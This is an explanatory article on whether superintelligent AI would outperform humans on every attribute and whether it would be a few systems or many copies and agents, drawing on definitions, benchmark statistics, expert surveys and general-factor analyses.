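# Would superintelligent AI surpass humans at everything, and would it be a few systems or many machines?

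## What the two questions ask

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does about as well as a typical person on most cognitive tasks, such as reading a contract, writing a program or planning a journey. Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains of interest. Discussions of such systems often assume that a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level would be better than people at everything. Some writers also assume there would be a few very powerful systems, while others assume a large population of agents and robots. How far these assumptions hold depends partly on what "everything" covers and on what counts as a single AI.

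### AGI and superintelligence

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Definitions still vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes that definition and cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial test of whether systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

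The term "high-level machine intelligence" has more than one meaning. In one common usage, it means AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The expert surveys of 2016 and 2022 asked about a much harder standard, set out in AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That wording comes closest to "everything", but respondents were told to ignore any aspect of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being acceptable as a juror.

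Writers on superintelligence usually cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect that far outstrips the best human brains "in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The better-known definition, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This later definition doesn't mention the best human brains, so it is somewhat unclear which humans the machine has to beat.

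*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, removes that doubt with a stricter definition. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The report's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. An ASI must reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The report limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited tools could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain.

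Neither definition contains the words "every attribute". In Bostrom's sentence, "virtually all" allows exceptions, "domains of interest" excludes areas nobody cares about, and "cognitive performance" limits the comparison to mental work. Readers easily miss these limits. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, discussing Bostrom's book in the blog post *machine learning futures 6* (2016), gave the definition as outperforming humans in every intelligent capability that they express. A machine that trailed people at three tasks out of ten thousand could meet Bostrom's definition but would not meet Lawrence's paraphrase. Both versions are still about intelligence, as is the five-level scale of generality that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed in 2025. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that an agent at the top level of that scale can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. Those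 tasks do not include physical ones such as folding a shirt.

### Four kinds of attribute

A complete comparison between people and machines would cover cognitive tasks, physical skills, traits of character or experience, and resource traits.

Cognitive tasks range from proving a theorem to noticing that a colleague is upset. Burnell and colleagues divide the abilities behind them into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. They propose giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculating the share of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. The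 result is a profile of ten scores, so a system can be above the human median on nine faculties and below it on the tenth.

Carrying a full tray through a crowded restaurant is a physical skill. Google DeepMind researchers presented a framework called "Levels of AGI" in 2023. According to *Defining AI Agents*, physical abilities add to a system's generality in this framework but are not required for it. An AGI by this definition may have no body. The line between physical and cognitive abilities is blurred, though, because Burnell and colleagues count producing motor movements among their cognitive faculties.

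Patience, honesty and willingness to take risks are traits of character, and the capacity to feel pain is a trait of experience. Burnell and colleagues separate character from capability by calling character traits "propensities", meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence similarly leaves open whether the system has subjective experience, so a machine that outthinks every living scientist could meet the definition without feeling anything.

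Resource traits include the energy, time and money that a system uses for a task. AI Impacts asks whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year counts as human-level, and distinguishes human-level ability at any cost from human-level ability at human cost. The latter is what matters to an employer. AI Impacts also imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser because its haircuts, though slightly worse, are very cheap.

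### Training a model and running it

To count AI systems, one needs to know roughly how developers make them. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how the program continues a piece of text. In pretraining, a computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous body of writing. In post-training, developers refine the model with examples and with rewards for good answers. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarises, describes post-training as a growing focus of efforts to improve AI capabilities.

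Once a model has been trained, an operator runs it by loading its parameters onto computer chips and supplying some text, such as instructions and a question. The program then produces its answer one fragment at a time, taking into account what it has already written. The same parameters can serve many runs at once, and each run is a copy of the model with its own context and task.

Copies of one model can behave differently. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) trace an AI agent's goals to its training data, the examples and rewards used in post-training, the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the environment in which the agent works. Copies of one model share the training but can differ in the rest. Arbel and colleagues also note that "copying" can mean duplicating the parameters alone, the parameters with their standing instructions, or a whole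 conversation up to the present moment.

### Five levels of counting

Suppose one company trains one model and runs 10,000 copies of it. Four thousand copies only answer questions in a chat window. Five thousand write software in teams of ten, with tools for editing files and running tests. The remaining thousand each steer a warehouse robot.

| Level | What counts as one | Number in the example |
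|---|---|---|
| Developer | An organisation that trains models | 1 |
| Model | One trained set of parameters | 1 |
| Copy | One running instance, with its own context and task | 10,000 |
| Agent | A copy, or several copies with tools, that takes actions in pursuit of a task | 1,500 |
| Robot body | One machine that moves and handles things | 1,000 |

The 1,500 agents are the 500 software teams and the 1,000 copies that steer robots. Two people can agree on every fact about this arrangement even if one calls it a single AI and the other calls it a workforce of thousands. The counts at different levels can also change independently. If each of the thousand steering copies directed ten robots, there would be 10,000 bodies and still one model. If ten rival companies each ran a hundred copies of their own models, there would be ten times as many developers and a tenth as many copies.

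Small versions of this already exist. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a demonstration in which nine agents worked in parallel on one research problem and shared their findings through a common forum. Arbel and colleagues cite the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which its maker says can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

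Which level matters depends on why one is asking. The number of developers affects who controls the technology, and the number of copies affects how much work it can do. The agent is probably the natural unit for legal responsibility, but it is also the hardest to count. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, and ask whether the copies are one agent or seventeen. Their answer depends on the copies' goals. They compare the copies with twins, whom the law has to treat as two agents if neither cares what happens to the other, and as one if each is content so long as either of them gets what she wants. This test is hard to apply to real systems because copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and nobody can yet read an AI's goals reliably from its parameters.

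Counting hardware can give too many AI systems or too few. Arbel and colleagues point out that a single conversation may move between chips in several data centres. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, describes one model on one cluster of chips providing conversation for a hundred "virtual friends". Shiller counts each friend separately because each occupies its own place in somebody's life.

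The question about abilities also depends on what counts as one system. In 1998 Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might be an ensemble of networked computers, but he excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he had a separate category for groups. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives his definition as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Genewein and colleagues say that one ASI may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, and they compare it with large groups of experts partly to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives. A single copy might be no better than a good engineer while 10,000 copies together outperform an engineering firm,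 so whether "the AI" has surpassed people would depend on which of the two is meant.

### The main positions

On abilities, some writers expect general intelligence to bring superiority in practically every field. Others expect lasting jaggedness, with AI far ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others that people find easy. One could also hold that intelligence, however great, does not by itself bring traits such as kindness or low energy use. On number, one view is that AI leads to a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The opposing view is that it leads to a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers, human or AI, have comparable capability. The patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general capability first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear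 what societies of superintelligent systems would look like, and sketch both huge collectives of near-identical instances and a shifting market of varied specialists. Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions of "digital minds", AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a personality, by the early 2030s. He expects only a small share of them to have bodies.

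## What being better at everything requires

An AI system can be better than people on average, better on most attributes, or at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Only the last is dominance, and it is by far the hardest to achieve because being worse on even one attribute rules it out.

Some AI test results show how narrowly a system can miss being better at everything. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reproduces the scores of four models on 17 standard tests from Google's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro averages about 72% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 about 58%. Gemini 3 Pro is ahead on 16 of the tests, but it does not dominate GPT-5.1 because it scores 76.2% to GPT-5.1's 76.3% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. It does dominate its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with higher scores on all 17 tests.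 A difference of a tenth of a percentage point is probably noise, so a claim of dominance over a long list of attributes can depend on a few near-ties.

### From the average to the lowest score

The generalised mean is a formula that runs from the ordinary average to the lowest score:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

Here s_i is the score on ability i, n is the number of abilities, and p sets how far a strong score can make up for a weak one. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At p = 0 it is defined by its limit, the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores). As p goes to minus infinity, M_p approaches the lowest score. For two scores of 90 and 10, M_p is 50 at p = 1, 30 at p = 0 and 18 at p = −1, and it approaches 10 as p falls further. No value of p represents "better on most", which depends on the number of wins and not on their size.

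In *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models on ten abilities. They took the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests, and weighted them equally. They count full marks on all ten as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
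| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| Average | 27% | 57% |

These figures are out of date, but they show how an average can hide a serious weakness. GPT-5's 57% includes a zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, yet they add up the scores, which lets high ones make up for a zero. They acknowledge the problem, writing that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

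Fourati proposes a stricter way to calculate the total. He starts with a slightly different average for GPT-5, 58%, and recalculates it for values of p between −1 and 1. GPT-5 scores 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0, and 0% at p = −0.5 or below. Its average score over the whole range is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

The 16% depends partly on an arbitrary choice. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were a hundred times smaller, the 16% would fall to about 10%. The 24% also depends partly on that number, and on the arbitrary choice to stop at p = −1. Fourati notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since GPT-5.1's scores on the paper's 17 benchmarks range from 1% to 94%.

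His more general point, that the weakest ability can matter most, doesn't depend on these choices. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from zero to 30% and the other scores in the table stayed the same, the average would rise by only three points, to 60%, but the geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%.

Both totals are capped at the human level. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so its score wouldn't rise even if it outperformed every living mathematician. A system can therefore average 100% only by getting full marks on all ten abilities, which makes its lowest score 100% too. The two methods set the same standard for success but give different measures of how far a system is from meeting it.

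### Comparing a system with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues score a system on each of ten faculties by the share of a human sample that it beats, and they don't combine the scores into a total. They set no formal pass mark for AGI, but they describe some example profiles. A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle in at least some real situations. One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty. They mention in a footnote a somewhat stronger test, in which the system must equal the best person in the sample on every faculty, but the uncertainty of such a maximum is hard to estimate.

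Plenty of competent adults would fail to score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. The real share must be larger, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Even a score at the 99th percentile would not show that a system surpasses every human, because the sample is unlikely to include the best chess player or the best translator. Burnell and colleagues call for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from such a result.

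The number of attributes also depends on how finely one divides them. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing combines full marks for recognising speech with zeros for keeping a rhythm, judging music and hearing whether two made-up words rhyme. Counting these skills separately would give more areas where GPT-5 trails people, even though its abilities would be the same.

### A toy model

A simple model shows how the number of attributes interacts with the tendency of abilities to rise together. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Let D_i be the AI's lead over people on attribute i, so that a negative D_i means that the AI is behind:

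D_i = d + √ρ·G + √(1−ρ)·e_i

The average lead is d. G is luck that affects every attribute, such as a better training method, and e_i is luck that affects only attribute i. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between the leads on any two attributes is ρ, so the leads are independent when ρ = 0 and identical when ρ = 1.

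If d = 2, the AI leads by two standard deviations on average. It then has a 97.7% chance of being ahead on any given attribute, whatever the value of ρ, but its chance of being ahead on all of them depends heavily on ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Ahead on average | Ahead on all of 100 attributes | Ahead on all of 1,000 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 1 | 0.10 | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
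| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At ρ = 0, the figure for 100 attributes is 0.977 raised to the 100th power. The AI is almost certain to have the higher average and to lead on most attributes, but it usually trails on two or three. A high correlation makes the AI likely to lead on every attribute, but it also makes the outcome closer to all-or-nothing, and at ρ = 1 there is a 2.3% chance that the AI trails on everything.

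A larger lead can make dominance likely even without a high correlation. With ρ = 0, raising d to 3 increases the chance of leading on all 100 attributes from 0.10 to 0.87. So one can expect dominance either because abilities rise together, which has to be measured, or because the machine is so far ahead that random shortfalls on particular attributes don't matter.

The weakest assumption in the model is that d is the same for every attribute. If the AI's expected lead were −2 on one attribute and +2 on the other 99, its chance of leading on all 100 could not exceed 2.3% at any value of ρ. One ability that training barely touches, or one trait that has little to do with intelligence, could therefore make dominance very unlikely.

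### Tasks that leave no room above people

In the toy model, a lead can also be any size, but some tasks limit how large it can be. A scale of ability relative to people makes this clearer, and most of the examples come from board games.

| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The machine can do nothing that people can't | Chess programs of 1966 against a master |
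| Infrahuman | It is weaker but produces some surprising moves | Chess programs of 1986 against a master |
| Par-human | It wins some games and loses others | A home chess computer of 1991 against a strong amateur |
| High-human | It is level with exceptional people | The best chess computers just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | It always wins | Chess programs of 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Chess programs of about 2016 |
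| Strongly superhuman | It is far ahead, often for reasons that people don't follow | Go programs of 2017 |
| Optimal | Nobody could do better, even in principle | Draughts programs of 2007 |

The order can change from task to task. A strongly superhuman program may still have weak spots. If it beats every master but occasionally makes a move that a master can see is wrong, it is not yet efficient. In noughts and crosses, anyone can learn perfect play in an afternoon, so the top of the scale is the human level and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child.

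Strictly speaking, no machine can be better than people at everything, because people already perform some tasks as well as possible. Dominance therefore requires only a tie on those tasks. Whether a task has such a limit depends on the measure of performance. A machine cannot add two and three more accurately than a person, but it can do so billions of times faster.

### Dominance arrives with the slowest skill

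These ceilings are rare enough in rich domains that a machine can far surpass people in one skill while still catching up in another. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, pointed out that if skills develop at different rates, "human-level AI" will already be well past people at many skills by the time it matches them at the last one. Grace's example was arithmetic, at which any human-level AI built in 2015 would have been far better than people.

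Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine reaches human speed at ten skills, one each year, and that its speed at each then doubles every year. When it matches people at the tenth skill, it is already faster than they are at the other nine, and 512 times as fast at the first. Calling the machine "human-level" at that point would wrongly suggest that it and people are evenly matched.

AI Impacts (2014) makes the same argument under the heading "'Human-level' is superhuman". The argument assumes only that skills reach the human level at different times and that at least some of them keep improving afterwards. The size of the machine's lead depends on how spread out those times are and how fast it improves in between. The machine might greatly exceed people in half of all domains and only just match them in the rest, so it would not necessarily be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

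The argument applies only if "human-level" means at least as good as humans at every skill. AI Impacts considers a looser meaning, "competitive with a human", in which the machine has some superhuman talents and lacks some human skills. This meaning is too broad, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and by that standard a microscope might count as superhuman. The strict meaning can exclude an AI over skills that matter little. If a few customers prefer human waiters, AI has not replaced people in every useful skill, but that has little effect on anything else. AI Impacts therefore warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies. A system that was excellent at AI research but very bad at waiting tables could still change the world a great deal.

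### What researchers forecast for "every task"

AI Impacts has also surveyed AI researchers about when to expect something close to dominance. It asks them when high-level machine intelligence, in the strict sense of "every task", will be feasible, whether or not it is adopted. It asks separately when all occupations will be fully automatable. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance.

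| Answers collected | Every task | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey. The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio gives the 2022 date for every task as 2059, a year earlier than the table does.

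An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation. The forecast date for all tasks should therefore be no earlier than the date for all occupations, yet it is decades earlier. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the latest survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may account for part of it. Perhaps people think of AI test problems when asked about "every task" and of plumbers and nurses when asked about "all occupations". The gap makes 2042 a doubtful estimate of when machines will match people at literally everything.

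Others also tend to drop the word "every" when they report the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey but describes the question about tasks using the looser standard, which covers only most human professions.

Forecasters give earlier dates for narrower questions. In spring 2026, forecasters estimated when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction.

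The AI Impacts dates also depend on statistical choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). A single median also hides wide disagreement between respondents, as AI Impacts stressed when it published the 2023 results.

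For the latest survey, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. It sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

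## Whether abilities rise together in AI systems

AI systems that do better on one kind of test tend to do better on others. Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people in 1904. He found that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed that a single general factor lay behind them. A general factor is a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Several researchers have calculated one for language models, and it appears to be stronger than the human one.

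### How to extract a general factor

The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Because tests use different scales, researchers first standardise each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. On any test, a score of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average model.

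They then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together along a perfectly straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if models that do better on one test tend to do worse on the other.

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so K tests have a total variance of K. If the first component has variance λ₁, its share of the total is λ₁/K. When every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, this works out as

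share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Five uncorrelated tests give a share of 20%. If every pair of the five correlates at 0.5, the share is 60%, and at 0.875 it is 90%. The share also falls as tests are added. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 75% for two tests and 54% for twelve.

Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, and it can be sizeable if the table is small. Researchers therefore compare the real table with tables of random or scrambled scores, where any relation between tests is due to chance. They usually keep a component only if it is larger than the matching component in 95% of those tables.

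Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores.

### What researchers have found

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models. Of these, 19 had results on all five of his main tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. A single component accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. When the scores were scrambled, the largest component accounted for more than 41% only one time in twenty.

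*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a public leaderboard on which one operator runs all the tests in the same way, which makes the scores easier to compare. Four of the twelve tests imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyses scores from the same leaderboard for more models. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creativity, which many people regard as separate from test-taking ability.

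| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |

The studies use slightly different methods and numbers of tests, so the order of the rows means little. The creativity factor also remained when the researchers controlled for reasoning ability, so it is not just a measure of reasoning.

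A general factor predicts scores fairly well. Zhu left out each of the four work-related tests in turn and estimated a model's score on it from the model's average on the other eleven. This average explained 77% of the variation in the missing scores. Using three separate factors instead raised the figure to 81%, which suggests that a single number misses some information, but the gain disappeared with some other prediction methods. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that tests in different categories correlate only somewhat less than tests in the same category, with median correlations of 0.68 and 0.79 respectively.

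Researchers disagree about how many smaller factors accompany the large one. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60, and notes that the number depends heavily on the rule for deciding which factors to keep. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests too narrow to cover the relevant abilities.

### Why the factor may look stronger than it is

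Part of the general factor's strength comes from mixing old and new models. Developers build each model to improve on the last, so a recent model beats an old one at almost everything. Testing children aged four to fourteen together would produce a very strong general factor for the same reason, which is why psychologists usually compare people of similar age.

To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each test by release date, then analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of tests remained positively correlated. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. After adjusting for date, the factor's share of the variation that tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from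 a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 33.

Model size also accounts for some of the correlation between abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 language and reasoning tasks. It fell to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters.

Someone choosing between two models released this month should remove the trend. For a forecast of future AI, however, the trend is part of the evidence, because it shows that many abilities have risen together as the field has advanced.

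Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On four tests, its share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. He attributes the decline to specialisation, as developers began to build models that reason at length, use tools or focus on code.

The last figure is too weak to support this. When Krakauer scrambled the data for the seven models of the middle period, the first component reached 64% about one time in twenty. Chance produces large components even more easily with only four models, so 64% is compatible with anything from a strong factor to none. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm the later change statistically. On five tests, he reports a fall from 92% to 77% between the two earlier periods, with seven models in each. That may be real specialisation,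 or the tests may have become too easy. Once most models score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences between them are largely noise, which lowers the test's correlation with others. When Krakauer pools models from all periods, the first component's share on four tests is still 93%.

Shared training data is another possible explanation for the factor. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers know which tests the public will look at. The models are also less independent than a sample of people. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and points out that many are modified or merged versions of a few originals. Treating each as a separate case makes results look more precise than they are. Duplicates don't seem to create the factor, though. When Zhu kept only one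 version of each model, the factor's share of the common variation rose to 90%.

The choice of tests is a more serious limitation, because a general factor can only cover abilities that somebody has measured. Zhu left the only test with images out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. None of Krakauer's or Zhu's tests involves handling a physical object. Even some written tests don't fit the general pattern. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a difficult test of general knowledge, though few models had taken both. In a small sample, Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between scores on picture puzzles and average scores on standard tests.

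### Why a strong factor does not establish dominance

A strong general factor means that models that do better on one test tend to do better on others, but the gap between AI and people can still differ from test to test.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 30 |
| Typical person | 50 | 90 |

Across the three models, the correlation between the tests is 1 and the first component accounts for 100% of the variation, so the general factor is as strong as it can be. Yet every model scores above the typical person on test A and far below the typical person on test B.

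This happens because standardising removes each test's average. If all three models gained 65 points on test B, they would go from behind people to ahead of them or close behind, but every correlation would stay the same. The calculation doesn't use human scores. A strong factor is therefore some evidence for a high correlation ρ in the toy model of dominance, but not evidence that the AI's expected lead is the same on every attribute.

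Abilities can also rise together at different speeds. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year on a test of general knowledge and 34 on competition mathematics. Two such abilities would be strongly correlated across models released over several years, but they could still pass human level years apart.

Haznitrama and colleagues compared models and people more directly, using ten models and small groups of volunteers. They adapted tests that psychologists use to study reasoning, spatial memory and the ability to notice that a rule has changed. On the spatial task, people mainly had trouble remembering earlier moves, but several models did badly even when given the full history of moves. The study also measured how closely each model agreed with people on which versions of the tests were harder. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.72 and 0.79, close to the median of 0.79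 between one person and another. The other eight models had scores that were near zero or negative. The human sample was too small to settle much, but the results illustrate how models that share a strong general factor can still have a different pattern of strengths from people.

### One power or many skills

Statistics alone cannot show why test scores rise together, because two different explanations both predict a general factor. Spearman thought that a kind of "mental energy" lay behind the scores, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen later suggested processing speed or efficient brains. On this view, intelligence is a single power from which many abilities follow. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test might draw on many small mental processes, and that any two tests would be correlated because they used some of the same ones.

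An AI system's scores on different tests may rise together because one general ability produces them all, or because developers add data and practice in many areas at once. In the first case, improving the general ability should also improve abilities that nobody has trained or tested much. In the second, those abilities may stay behind.

The first view is often associated with people who expect AI to surpass humans across the board, but some of them claim less than that. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, accept in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* that intelligence consists of many skills, with "substantial overlap" between them. They say that if one sister writes better music and the other better novels, it may be hard to call either smarter, but if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand,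 it would be silly to treat them as equals. Their argument about danger requires AI to surpass people at skills of great practical importance, but not at everything.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) drew a stronger conclusion from the variety of skills. He argued that intelligence is not a single dimension, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that neither people nor AI systems have general-purpose minds. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has also argued that human intelligence is specialised rather than general. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends the related view that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and that any attempt to reduce it to one number is arbitrary. On this view, an AI system could be far better than people in one domain and worse in another, or make surprising mistakes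 in a domain where it is otherwise superb.

Kelly is probably right that intelligence has several dimensions, but it doesn't follow that all comparisons of intelligence are meaningless. A machine ahead of people on every dimension would be smarter however the dimensions were weighted. A machine ahead on most of them would be smarter under many reasonable weightings, though the lack of a single scale would leave some room for disagreement.

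François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, makes a different objection. As Krakauer summarises it, skill differs from intelligence, because developers can get high scores from a model by training it on enough data, without giving it any general ability to reason. The psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found a general factor in 591 models, also preferred to call it general achievement, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If they are right, a strong factor may partly reflect how much preparation a model has had.

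Evidence of direct trade-offs between skills is harder to find. Krakauer removed the general factor from his five tests and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that a gain in one ability comes at the expense of another. However, removing the general factor produces nearly that result by itself. When five tests have almost equal weights, the remainders of each model's scores add up to roughly zero, so a positive remainder on one test requires negative ones elsewhere. If the remainders also vary by the same amount on every test, their average correlation has to be about −0.25. A model with a negative remainder in coding might still code better than its predecessor, just by less than its overall improvement would suggest.

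Other results point more directly to specialisation. Hardy and colleagues report that larger models can do better on one benchmark but worse on another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a second component that separates models good at using tools from models good at vision and mathematics. This component is much smaller than the general one and only borderline significant. Current models therefore seem to have some trade-offs between abilities, but these are minor compared with the tendency for abilities to rise together.

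### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Some people cite a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, as proof that no intelligence can be better than others at everything. To see how the theorem works, suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. A program that always repeats the second digit is right for exactly four of the eight possible sequences, and so is one that always switches to the opposite digit. Every other rule also gets four right, because each opening pair is followed by a 0 in one sequence and a 1 in another.

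David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems on a finite set of options. The result gives each problem equal weight and assumes that no algorithm checks the same option twice. An algorithm that beats another on some problems must therefore lose to it on others, so no algorithm can be superior at everything in this very broad sense.

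The theorem doesn't settle whether AI could surpass people at everything they care about, because it averages over all problems equally, including those with no pattern. Almost every long sequence of random digits has no pattern. Real tasks have structure: objects persist, sentences have grammar, and yesterday's weather helps predict today's. If only the sequences 000 and 111 ever occurred, the program that repeats would always be right and the one that switches would always be wrong.

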